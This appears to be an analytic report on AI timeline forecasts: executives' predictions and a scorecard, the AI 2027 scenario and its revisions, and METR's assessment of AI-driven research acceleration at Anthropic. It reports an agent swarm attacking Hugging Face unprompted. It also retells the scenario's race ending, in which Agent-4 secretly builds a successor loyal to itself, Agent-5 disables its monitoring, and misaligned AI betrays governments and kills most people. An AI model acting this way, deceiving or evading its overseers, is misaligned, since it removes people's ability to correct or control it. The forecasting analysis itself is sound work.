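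Amodei also warned about 2027 in the September essay. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This could disrupt daily life even if few people had adopted AI. But he was describing what a badly controlled swarm might be able to do, so he would not be proved wrong if no such attack happened in 2027.

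### Altman and Hassabis

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, Altman wrote that agents that could do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems that could come up with novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that could do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He expected the 2030s to be very different from any earlier time, but he also expected people to go on loving their families, playing games and swimming in lakes.

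The 2026 forecast requires only a few original results, and the mathematical work probably meets that requirement. No one can score the 2027 forecast without a standard for how skilled the robots must be, because factory robots have done real-world tasks for decades.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced two internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Greenblatt found it unclear how much the 2028 date was a prediction and how much an ambitious goal. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It described the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because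 OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had met it, this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

Hassabis has mostly given later dates than Amodei. In autumn 2024 he said AGI was perhaps ten years away, and by January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. Lockwood, who keeps a list of such predictions, also records him as saying that AGI would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035.

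### The forecasts as of December 2026

| Who and when | Claim | Target date | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI could arrive, or take much longer | 2026 at the earliest | Not checkable, because no outcome would contradict it |
| Anthropic's post, March 2025 | Powerful AI expected | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not due |
| Anthropic's submission, March 2025 | Powerful AI will exist | By January 2029 | Not due |
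| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed; Axios reported 90% at Anthropic in January 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed, though he said only "may" |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not due |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI systems that produce novel insights | 2026 | Met, on a low bar |
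| Altman, June 2025 | Robots that do real-world tasks | 2027 | Not due |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not due |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI | 2028 to 2030 | Not due |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI could arrive, or be considerably further out | 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest | Not checkable, for the same reason as in 2024 |
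| Amodei, September 2026 | An agent swarm could take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Not due |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Cancer and other major diseases gone | Before November 2036 | Not due |

Both misses are Amodei's forecasts about AI-written code. The two successes depend on loose wording or on the company's own judgement. Four results are too few to work out a success rate.

### What insiders know and what they gain

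People inside AI companies have information that others lack. *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios report on Amodei's opposition to handing government over to AI, says that in November 2026 many people at Anthropic believed superintelligence would arrive soon. It also says that employees there and at OpenAI worried that internal models were advancing too fast to release safely. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the idea that Amodei spreads fear to protect his market position. Ojha thinks Amodei is close to the frontier of AI and feels obliged to describe what is coming.

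But early access to a model helps mainly with forecasts of the next few months, and much less with forecasts of what researchers will build in two or three years. The 90% code forecast covered only the next three to six months, where inside knowledge should have helped most, and Amodei was still too early. Greenblatt also knew of nobody at Anthropic in 2025 who expected powerful AI so soon, apart from Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark. He thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later, but those colleagues had access to much the same models and reached different dates.

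The heads of AI companies also have a financial interest in saying that powerful AI is close. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Amodei called for a slowdown in September while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A press report ahead of the listing valued the company at $1.45 trillion. Investors will pay that price only if they expect enormous future profits, and a forecast that powerful AI is close gives them a reason to expect those profits. Quartz read even the January essay as partly a positioning statement, though the essay is largely about dangers.

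In 2007, long before his company existed, Amodei told a friend that the Singularity, the point at which AI surpasses the human brain, would arrive by 2040, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*, which cites The New York Times. He had no investors to impress then, so he probably sincerely believes superintelligence is coming, though this doesn't explain why he later moved the date so much closer.

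The heads of AI companies could all be honest and still give dates that are too early on average, because people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to start AI companies, and investors are more likely to fund the confident ones. Hassabis, who works for a company that can fund AI research from its other businesses, gives later dates. That fits this explanation, but he is only one example.

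Alberto notes that some readers treat Amodei's call for slower development as marketing too. If early dates and calls for delay both count as marketing, nothing Amodei could say would count against the theory that his statements are marketing. As with Gawdat's "clear slip", a more useful question is how much more likely the statement is if it is well founded than if it is not. Suppose a chief executive with strong internal evidence for an early date has a 90% chance of announcing one, and a chief executive with weak evidence has a 60% chance. An outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that the evidence was strong should then raise that only to 60% after the announcement.

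Actions that set a company back are better evidence that it believes its own warnings, because it would have less reason to take those actions if it didn't. Anthropic, for example, has postponed its next model by at least six weeks. Its new rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones sets it back less, and Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the post that announced the rule.

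## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions up to August 2026

The heads of AI companies have mostly given dates without showing how they reached them. AI 2027 includes definitions, models and numbers along with its story, so that critics could look for mistakes and the forecasters could later grade their own predictions. The forecasters have since moved their dates later and then earlier again.

### Who wrote it and how

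Kokotajlo wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, a forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text in a livelier style, and the group published it in April 2025.

The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario through to an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and took comments from more than 100 people.

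Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario of this kind in August 2021. He and his colleagues credit it with predicting $100 million training runs and US export controls on AI chips more than a year before ChatGPT, though they admit it got many other things wrong. This is modest evidence of skill, because many people publish predictions and readers mostly hear about the forecasters who did well.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

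The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that is good at AI research. Its AI agents first help engineers write code, then take over the coding, and later the research. Each generation speeds up work on the next.

AI 2027 measures this speedup with a research multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which by the scenario's estimate account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual speed, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI progress as a whole only about five times as fast.

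| Date in the scenario | Research multiplier | What OpenBrain's AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Solve well-specified coding problems quickly, but not long tasks |
| January 2027 | 3 | Design and run experiments almost as well as the best human experts |
| March 2027 | 4 | Do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply |
| June 2027 | 10 | Do most AI research, with some help from people on planning and choice of experiments |
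| August 2027 | 25 | Do all the mental work of AI research better than the best people |
| September 2027 | 50 | The same, with 300,000 copies that each think about 50 times as fast as a person |

Superintelligence follows in December 2027.

By March in the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. Its research still goes only four times as fast, because experiments need chips and extra coding helps less and less. The research multiplier rises from 4 to 50 in the next six months, mainly because AI also acquires research taste. OpenBrain had found this skill hard to train, since feedback is slow and there is little data. If it stayed hard to train, a real company could automate all its coding and still be stuck near a multiplier of 4, with superintelligence years away.

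AI 2027 dates each step by estimating how long it would take human researchers alone, then dividing by a multiplier for how much AI would speed up the work. For example, if a step would take people eight years and the multiplier averages 25, it takes just under four months. A high multiplier also means that researchers run out of possible improvements sooner. If that would take humans alone five to ten years, a multiplier of 100 would shorten it to 18 to 37 days.

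The writers were much more confident in their forecasts for 2025 and 2026, which mostly extended existing trends, than in those for 2027. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, going from automated coding to superintelligence would take several years.

### What ordinary people notice

In the scenario's 2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but few people use them. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected most people to insist on approving every purchase at first and then, over a few years, to let assistants make small purchases without approval.

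In the AI 2027 scenario, AI has taken some jobs and created others by late 2026. Junior software engineers struggle to find work, while people who can manage teams of AI agents earn a lot. The stock market has risen 30% in a year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. The scenario is compatible with little change in most people's working lives outside software.

The public sees little of the progress in the first half of 2027, because OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself. In July it releases a cheaper version of its automated coder that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers, and 10% of Americans, mostly young people, consider an AI a close friend. Among Americans, 25% approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against it, and 20% of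 Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

In the scenario, research inside one company speeds up in 2027 beyond what people can follow. The largest changes to daily life reach most households a year or two later. Widespread job losses happen in 2028 in both endings, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* dates the automation of most of the economy to about 2029.

### How control passes to AI in the two endings

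The two endings branch in October 2027. OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that Agent-4, the company's latest system, is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones they tried to give it. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In the race ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, while in the other ending it votes 6–4 to slow down.

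In the race ending, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November, and by December members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders rely on its advice. AI 2027 describes that December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. No one formally gives up control. In mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always grant it, and Agent-5 has disabled the system meant to monitor it. People can no longer take back the power they have delegated, though they don't know it.

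In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems persuade the two governments to replace both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to benefit both countries but really serves the systems that designed it. Diseases disappear and people live on a generous basic income until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. By then people have lacked control for about two and a half years without being able to see it.

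In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory. Researchers question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. They then build Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The US government also shuts down the projects of OpenBrain's leading American rivals and sells OpenBrain most of their chips, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The AI Futures Project dates superintelligence in this ending to April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending.

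A limited handover to AI follows in July 2028. The American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace treaty, and both governments agree to install a new AI whose duty to enforce it overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it. The Chinese government doesn't know the real terms, because its own misaligned AI has secretly betrayed it. In the United States, a committee of 10 to 20 technology executives and officials keeps control of AI. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever returns that power to the public.

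The group wrote the race ending first, as the course of events it found most plausible. It then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. It recommends neither and says the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. Its later work, AI 2040: Plan A, is a proposal for slower development, not a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

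### How the dates have changed

When the group published the scenario, it considered 2027 the single most likely year, but Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, which the scenario places in March 2027, was 2030. Changes the group made to its model in July 2025 moved the median a year and a half later.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
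|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Later than 2027 | 2030 | First forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model, and slower progress than in the scenario |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought necessary |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new forecasting methods, and a higher estimate of progress relative to the scenario |

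The first row is only roughly comparable with the others. A superhuman coder must do the best human coder's job faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The Automated Coder milestone is met when a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

News outlets reported the December revision as a delay. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the new model put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo himself said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. By April, he and Lifland had both moved their median dates for the Automated Coder earlier by about a year and a half, and those for TED-AI by a similar amount.

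The forecasters disagree much more about how late the milestone could arrive than their August medians suggest. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by some time in the first half of 2027. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030. Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, gave a 90% chance by 2050, and Lifland by 2070. These forecasts, too, assume no deliberate slowdown.

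### The time-horizon trend behind the dates

The AI Futures Model, which the group introduced in December 2025, estimates first when AI will automate coding, then when it will automate research taste, and finally how fast it will improve itself. For the first estimate, the model originally used METR's time horizons to work out how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an AI needs to become an Automated Coder.

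METR published a revised series of 50% time horizons in January 2026. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024.

Small differences in doubling time have large effects. If AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour and the Automated Coder needs one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double 11 times. That takes about five years at 5.5 months per doubling, the median that Kokotajlo and Lifland used before April 2026, and three years and eight months at Kokotajlo's new estimate of 4 months. In the same revision, he cut the horizon he thought necessary from three working years to one, which in this example saves about six months, much less than the faster doubling saves.

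Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the series would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the rest. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 was from under 3 hours to over 12. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR changed the tasks and its testing software, the estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 to 89 days.

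One working year is about 125 times METR's 16-hour limit, so METR cannot measure the last seven doublings of the forecast with its current tasks.

### Objections to the time-horizon method

In 2025 a blogger who posts as titotal published a detailed critique of the original model. One objection was to its assumption that the time horizon may grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit within 40 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date.

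Under this assumption, the starting point has little effect on the forecast date. A system with a one-hour horizon would reach a horizon of one working year in about 27 months, and a system with a one-minute horizon would take about 33. With a constant doubling time of 4 months, the weaker system would be two years behind instead of six months. The forecast dates therefore depend mainly on the assumed acceleration.

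Some acceleration is plausible, because an AI that can plan and correct its own mistakes over a month may need to learn little more to do so over a year, and METR's data show faster doubling since 2024. But nobody knows how fast the doubling time will shrink. Lifland and colleagues now concede that people disagree strongly about this, that different assumptions about it can lead to vastly different dates, and that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

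Another objection was that a graph in AI 2027 did not show what the model predicted. The group acknowledged the error and replaced the curve in December 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a correct curve from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve.

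Other critics doubt that METR's tasks resemble real work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in 2025 that the tasks are tidy, isolated projects with clear measures of success, and that almost none involve working with other people. METR rated the messiness of its longer tasks on a scale from 0 to 16, and they averaged 3.2, with none above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI might also improve more slowly at other kinds of work than at software.

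METR replies that the trend was much the same for its messier tasks as for its tidier ones, but this is only partly reassuring because none of the tasks was very messy. AI 2027 also allowed extra time for the gap between METR's tasks and real engineering, and its first milestone requires AI to automate only coding. The objection is therefore stronger against people who use the trend to predict the automation of all office work than against AI 2027.

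Second Thoughts also cited METR's study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That evidence looks weaker now, because time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling time implied. At that rate, the one-hour horizon of early 2025 would have reached about four hours by spring 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

### Why the group added coding uplift and revenue

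Because of these weaknesses, the group looked for other ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project said that a solid trend in coding uplift would be significantly better evidence than METR's trend, and by August it had a model based on uplift. This is now the group's favourite method because it is less uncertain about how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than about what time horizon it would have, and because the result depends less on whether growth accelerates.

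An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't speed programmers up, so the simplest version of the model assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling of the amount above 1 every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028, six months later than his overall median.

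The evidence on today's uplift is poor. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4 times, which is probably too high. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 times for AI research work as a whole. The table shows how the date changes with the estimate, and how it changes if the uplift above 1 takes twice as long to double.

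| Uplift in August 2026 | Automated Coder if the amount doubles every 5 months | Automated Coder if it doubles every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 | May 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 4 | September 2027 | Late 2028 |

The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date compared with Anthropic's long-term trend. The doubling time would also look too short if staff became more enthusiastic each month, though exaggeration by a constant factor would not distort it much. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think growth is slower.

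The third method is to track revenue. The AI Futures Project had suggested watching whether income from AI coding would soon exceed the combined income of all software engineers. By February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, according to the project. Revenue is harder to exaggerate than survey answers, but it also depends on prices. Competition among equally good coding agents could keep revenue low even after AI had taken over most of the work.

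All three methods give similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues find surprising and somewhat encouraging. However, the same three forecasters chose the inputs for every method, and many of those inputs are personal judgements, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

### How the writers graded their predictions for 2025

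Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, dismissed AI 2027 as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They concluded that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

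| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Value of the leading AI company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how they combine the results. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the individual predictions, a method they trusted less, gave 75%. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

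Second Thoughts objects that the 65% figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in real work. Coding uplift, which is more relevant, was at only 17% of the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute this to having overestimated uplift in early 2025, so the scenario started from too high a number. That accounts for much of the gap without assuming slow growth since then, but it also means AI was helping programmers far less than they had believed when they chose their dates.

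In the scenario, takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, starts about 21 months after April 2025 and ends about 33 months after it. At 65% of that pace, takeoff would start after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) and end after about 51 (33 ÷ 0.65).

| Pace relative to the scenario | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | After 21 months, January 2027 | After 33 months, around the end of 2027 |
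| 90% | After 23 months, March 2027 | After 37 months, May 2028 |
| 75% | After 28 months, August 2027 | After 44 months, December 2028 |
| 65% | After 32 months, December 2027 | After 51 months, July 2029 |

These dates count from January 2027, but the scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that milestone moves to about March 2028, and at 75% to November 2027. November 2027 is also Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder, although he reached it by combining several methods.

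The calculation assumes that the pace measured in 2025, when people still did most AI research, will continue once AI does most of it. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. When they allowed for this, the 65% pace implied a takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030, instead of between late 2027 and mid-2029.

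## The November 2026 report on Anthropic and the return to 2027

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project had to infer how much AI was speeding up AI research from staff surveys, revenue and coding tests. On 5 November METR published the results of eleven weeks inside Anthropic, concluding that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Five days later Lifland and colleagues moved their main forecasts into 2027 and gave METR's findings as the biggest reason.

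### What METR could examine

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen staff and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, the efficiency of algorithms, code volumes, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

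Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and gave feedback, according to METR passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR believed they knew as much as anyone at Anthropic about measuring the speed-up. Their help made the assessment better informed but also made METR partly dependent on what the company chose to collect and explain. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

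In exchange for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and could state its main conclusions freely. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

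The redactions are a serious problem because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's team disagreed about the findings, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, though most of those who worked on the project settled on a speed-up factor of about two. Another qualified team with the same data might have reached a different number.

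### The bend in Anthropic's benchmark scores

Most of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish concerns AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The current rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

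METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method it used, according to Bot Mutiny. But Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version of the analysis gave a figure of around two.

According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord reads the same graph differently. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. A single year of data cannot easily show which reading is right, because at 1.4 times the old rate, scores would rise by 21 points in a year, and a jump of about 8 points would bring the total to the same 29.

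Anthropic's three unreleased models help distinguish the two readings. Code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, they finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz says someone who saw only the public models could reasonably describe a jump at Mythos but otherwise no change in the speed of progress. He thinks the internal models rule that out because their scores continue along the steeper line. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before.

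| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR, from Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Ord, with a one-off jump at Mythos | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a good reply for people who trust METR's judgement, but others cannot check the redacted evidence. More benchmark scores would help test Ord's view, because if he is right and no further jump occurs, Anthropic's scores should rise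 by about 21 points over the next year rather than 29.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, so its old rate was unusually low. Another is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make comparisons between companies misleading.

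The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist developed the catching-up explanation in November 2026 on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, his page of short notes. OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Each company's scores sped up once, by about the same factor, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit them with Anthropic's.

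Rodriguez says that a research breakthrough, new data or a hiring spree may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. OpenAI's faster rate also lasted, which weakens this argument. The shape of the trend line is more useful evidence. A new training method could produce one bend followed by steady progress, but if AI is increasingly responsible for the improvement, progress should keep getting faster as the AI gets better. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after Anthropic's bend. METR saw hints that some growth rates had recently risen further, though it hasn't published enough to show how strong those hints are.

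Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced, according to Rodriguez. The choice of index may still matter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd wrote in spring 2026 that the best guess was that Anthropic's index differed from Epoch's because Anthropic's included more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics had more influence on Epoch's. He thought Anthropic's was the better index to watch for signs of AI speeding up its own development.

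A speed-up at one company is enough to support some forecasts. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, for example, requires only one developer to reach it. The objection is stronger against claims that the whole industry has doubled its pace, or that the public will soon see AI improve twice as fast everywhere.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration first appeared. That makes sense, because a company needs time to use a new model to build a better one, so the first improvement is the hardest to attribute to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

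Still, scores began to rise faster at about the time that Claude became good enough to write code for hours without help, which suggests a connection. Staff told METR that AI had greatly sped up their work, and one said they had found promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. If an experiment becomes easy to set up, researchers can try ideas that they would once have rejected as too unlikely to succeed.

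Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and for the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR also pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate such gains. It now calls Anthropic's surveys "challenging to interpret", but counts them as consistent with a doubling.

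The meaning of a large productivity figure is unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict test for an earlier claim of fourfold gains. The company would have to be equally happy with its AI or with staff who had no AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The post expresses doubt that Anthropic's AI passed this test. An employee who does one coding task 12 times as fast might honestly report a large number without coming close to passing the test.

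The amount of code that staff merge is a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, fed this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is hard to verify when AI writes most of it. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

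McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August, but under human supervision. The speed-up so far has therefore come mainly from people using AI, and their time and judgement could still limit it.

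### Anthropic's own warning line

Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold, the point at which AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. By then it planned to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its own AI development. In its public risk report for August, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

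The private version of that report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the acceleration might plausibly have exceeded two. The uncertainty was too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

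In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy and said it looked as though the company had crossed it.

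McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic then stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expected from its next models, and that it was evaluating the implications. Companies can face legal action for misleading investors, which makes the statement more credible, but rapid progress also appeals to potential investors.

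### From a doubling to a speed-up of 1.7

Lifland and colleagues take METR's two estimates to mean that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They needed this number because a speed-up from hiring or a new training method would not compound in the same way as one from AI.

There are two simple ways to calculate 80% of a doubling. The first adds 80% to the old pace, which gives a speed-up of 1.8. But separate causes of speed usually multiply, so the second gives AI a factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74, and everything else a factor of 1.15, which together make 2. The second method matches the published 1.7, and the table uses it to show how much the answer depends on METR's two judgements.

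| Total speed-up | Part due to AI if its share is 80% | Part due to AI if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
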